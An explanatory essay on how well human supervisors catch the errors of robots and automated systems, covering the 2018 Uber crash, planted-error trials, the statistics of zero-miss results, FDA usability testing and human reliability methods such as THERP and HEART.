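In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was alone in the car, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators found that the software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. They also criticised the company's supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

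The driver could have braked, but she chose to look at her phone. Uber had also given her alone a long, dull monitoring job and removed a protection that didn't depend on the driver's attention. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it put two safety drivers in each car, according to Communications of the ACM.

People seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. These were the overseers' own judgments, and an employer or a court might still blame them.

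A serious reply to Elish is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flying task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the automation. But Sterz and colleagues point out that feeling accountable can also make people more stressed or defensive. A supervisor may stop the robot constantly for fear of being blamed for any accident, or never stop it for fear of being blamed for any delay.

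The two positions are easier to reconcile if responsibility depends on what the person could do. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. More than one person can meet those conditions. If a supervisor misses a failing drone because they are busy rescuing another, the manager who assigned them 15 drones may be responsible too.

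## How can one test whether people will catch a robot's errors?

Before any accident happens, an employer can test whether its supervisors can catch a robot's errors by making the robot go wrong on purpose while they work and recording what they do.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

Suppose a factory wants to test the workers who look after a robot that fits brackets to car doors. Its engineers start from the hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and how serious it would be. They pick errors that only a person, not a sensor, would catch, such as a bracket fitted upside down. Some should trigger no alarm, because silent failures are the hardest to handle. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites a study in which automated driving switched off without warning and 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane.

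The engineers plant each error at a random time and keep that time secret. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports an experiment in which people guided a robot while judging whether pairs of 3D shapes matched. The researchers disturbed the robot's laser scanner at a random moment in every trial, so participants could not predict when the fault would come, but anyone who did several trials could learn that one always came. The factory should therefore let many shifts pass without a planted error.

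Planted errors must not cause harm. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes a coffee-making robot in a public space that made planned errors at random, at most one per coffee. The robot then corrected each one, so customers still got the drink they had paid for. It also made unplanned errors, and the researchers recorded people's reactions to those too. In the door factory, someone with a secret list would have to remove the faulty doors before they left the building. Engineers should use only a simulator to test errors that could injure someone.

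Suppose the engineers plant 40 errors over several months.

| Result | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| Planted | 40 |
| Noticed by a worker | 30 |
| Noticed early enough to act | 26 |
| Corrected without causing a new error | 22 |

The workers noticed 75 per cent of the errors, but only 55 per cent of all the errors ended well. The engineers should also record how long workers took to notice each error and report the share noticed within the time budget. An average delay would leave out the ten errors that nobody noticed.

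Testers also need to count how often workers stop the robot when nothing is wrong. Otherwise, a worker who stopped it every minute would get an excellent score for catching errors.

A test of whether people catch a robot's errors has to include the participants who notice none in its results. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) evaluated software that detects a robot's errors from the reactions of the people around it. The researchers excluded participants who reported no errors and measured what share of the reported errors the software detected. Excluding them makes some sense when the software needs a reaction to detect an error, but in a test of people it would remove those who missed every error.

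### Why expected errors flatter the result

NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on simulated emergencies. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented in an unfamiliar way (*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). A factory that tests workers only on the robot faults from their training could likewise get perfect scores from people who would miss those faults in an unfamiliar form.

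Surprise also matters when the emergency is familiar. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), 20 pilots recovered from the same simulated stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Before the unannounced stall, the researchers told the pilots that this part of the session was about sensory illusions. They then asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which drew their eyes away from the instruments as the stall began. Although the pilots had practised the recovery procedure earlier in the session, they had significantly more trouble following it when the stall surprised them.

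A planted error properly surprises each worker only once. After that, the worker knows that more may come and watches more closely. Engineers running the test should therefore report results for the first planted error separately from results for later ones.

Frequent errors also inflate the result, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. But a test with realistically rare errors takes a long time. If the robot fits 100 brackets an hour and the engineers plant one error in every 1,000, a worker encounters one every ten hours, and 59 errors take 590 hours. That would be very expensive in a laboratory, but it costs much less in a working factory because the workers are there anyway.

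### How many errors a trial needs

A trial in which nobody misses an error doesn't show that nobody ever will. If people miss a share p of errors, the chance that they catch n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that would produce such a score only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound.

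| Errors planted, with none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If 15 participants each face one error and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18 per cent. For more than 30 trials, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had seen no complications and might conclude there was no risk. A single miss makes the trial considerably longer, because it then takes 93 errors to bring the upper bound down to 5 per cent.

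The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they are not if the same person faces many errors. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), six people completed 86 trials in which they dealt with staged faults in a laboratory robot by remote control. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (trials per person − 1) × r

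where r is the correlation between one person's results. With about 14 trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 5, so the 86 trials provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. If a trial of that size produced no misses, the upper bound would be about 16 per cent instead of the 3.4 per cent that 86 independent trials would give. Fifty-nine people facing one error each are far more informative than six people facing ten.

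### What medical device testing requires

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. For a surgical robot, that could mean 15 surgeons and 15 bedside assistants. The number comes largely from a 2003 study of a computer program, in which groups of 15 people found an average of 97 per cent of the known problems, and no group found less than 90 per cent.

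Fifteen people are enough to find design flaws, because a flaw needs to affect only one of them for the manufacturer to notice it. A flaw that affects 10 per cent of users has a 79 per cent chance of showing up at least once. But a test with 15 people cannot show that users miss fewer than 5 per cent of a robot's errors. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, nearly half of such tests would produce no misses. The FDA acknowledges that this kind of testing is mainly qualitative and does not aim to measure how often errors occur.

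Other parts of the guidance would improve any planted-error trial. The manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part, and participants should not think aloud as they work, because people don't do that in ordinary use. Some time should pass between training and testing, since people forget. The test should consider rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It should also record "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake or has difficulty but recovers before causing harm.

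The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the main changes align the guidance's terms with current standards, but its core expectations for testing remain the same. One of those standards is IEC 62366-1, the international standard on making medical devices safe to use. Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023) explains that regulators in Europe and the United Kingdom widely accept this standard. Regulators that rely on it don't specify a sample size.

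### Estimating the miss rate without a trial

The FDA tells manufacturers to rank mistakes by how much harm they could do, because the probability of a mistake is very difficult to determine. Safety analysts in industries such as nuclear power often need that probability anyway, to add human failures to their calculations of equipment failures. Estimating it is called human reliability analysis.

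The best-known method, THERP (technique for human error rate prediction), comes from a 1983 handbook for American nuclear plants. The analyst splits a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a valve, and looks up a failure probability for each. They adjust these probabilities for conditions such as stress, and for dependence between people. For example, a second person who would normally miss 10 per cent of errors may miss about 55 per cent of those that a close colleague has already missed.

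HEART (human error assessment and reduction technique) is quicker because it treats the task as a whole. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often a worker will fail to stop the bracket robot in time. HEART gives a routine, well-practised task a basic failure probability of 2 per cent. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. The analyst judges how much of each effect applies, here 20 per cent and 10 per cent:

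0.02 × (1 + 10 × 0.2) × (1 + 16 × 0.1) = 0.02 × 3 × 2.6 = 0.156

The worker would fail about 16 per cent of the time. A second analyst who applied the same method to the same robot but doubled both judgements would get 42 per cent.

These figures also transfer poorly to new robots because reading a gauge in a 1980s control room is a different task from recognising that a robot's learned movement looks odd. The probability of missing an error also depends on the robot, because people check less as it becomes more reliable, and a software update can change both its errors and the cues they produce. HEART is more useful for comparing two designs, for instance to see whether more time would help the worker more than extra training. A small trial can also expose a bad estimate. If 7 of 15 workers miss a planted error, an estimated miss rate of 16 per cent is almost certainly too low.

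### What each field can test

| | Inspection | Manufacturing | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a planted error | A picture of a known crack among ordinary pictures | A wrong part in the robot's tray | A 3-millimetre shift in the navigation of a model spine |
| Where to test | Everyday work | Commissioning, then ordinary shifts | Simulated operations |
| Main weakness | Planted cracks may look artificial | Workers are unusually alert around a new robot | The team knows that no patient is at risk |

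Inspection companies can learn from airports, where software adds X-ray images of weapons to pictures of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that security officers at one European airport caught 88 per cent of these planted threats. Fifty-one officers also rated 600 of the images and judged that 34 per cent showed the threat in an unnatural position or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with bags.

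An officer who learns to spot weapons that seem to float could score well without getting better at finding real ones. The planted threats are also far more common than real ones, so officers probably catch fewer than 88 per cent of comparable real threats. A bridge inspection company could keep its staff from learning to spot fakes by using photographs of real cracks from similar bridges. That would test only the person reading the pictures, so to test the robot as well, the company could mount a panel with known cracks along the robot's route.

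A factory could also use the three faults in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*: a task that stops halfway, a wrong setup, and a dropped object. The easiest time to plant errors is during commissioning, when engineers test a new cell before regular production. But workers expect trouble then, because a new robot makes many errors and has engineers standing around it. The factory should repeat the test several months later, when the robot runs well and the workers have other things to do.

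The test should also include tired workers. Pagliara and colleagues limited their test of manual bolting to 20 attempts, partly because fatigue would have worsened the operator's results for reasons unrelated to the equipment. That limit makes sense for testing equipment, but a factory needs to know how workers perform at the end of a night shift.

Hospitals can't plant errors during real operations, and most of the surgical drills described earlier tested what teams do once they know about an emergency. Ballas and colleagues started timing only when the surgeon recognised the emergency. To test whether surgeons notice an error, an instructor could secretly shift the tracking markers on a model spine and see whether the surgeon checks a landmark before drilling. Repeated emergency drills can still show whether the slowest teams improve. In Hübler and colleagues' cardiac arrest drills, teams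 began chest compressions sooner and more consistently, with the standard deviation of their times falling from 26 to 9 seconds.

### What near misses can add

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, sometimes because a person stepped in. Accident databases leave out most near misses, so they include failed interventions but few successful ones.

Suppose a hospital's robots make 60 dangerous errors in a year. Staff stop 57 of them, and the other three each injure a patient. An accident database would record only the three injuries, so it would look as if staff had caught no errors, when they had caught 95 per cent. If staff reported only a third of the errors they stopped, the hospital would count 19 successes and three injuries, a success rate of 86 per cent.

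Asking staff can reveal some of these events. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, a study at a Brazilian university hospital, 7 of 25 staff reported having experienced a situation that required emergency undocking, mainly because of power failures or an unstable system. Several of the 7 may have been describing the same operation, so the figure is not a count of events.

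Staff will report more if reporting doesn't get them into trouble. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation authority generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. A factory or hospital that sets up something similar should expect the number of recorded near misses to rise at first, because people report more of them. A manager who treats that rise as a sign of worsening safety will soon stop receiving reports.

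The robot can automatically log every stop and takeover, with the time and what it was doing. The worker then only needs to add a line about the reason, which helps to separate errors from needless stops. These logs leave out errors that nobody noticed, so someone also has to review a random sample of runs in which no one stepped in. Any errors found this way are good candidates for the next planted-error trial, since people have already missed them once.
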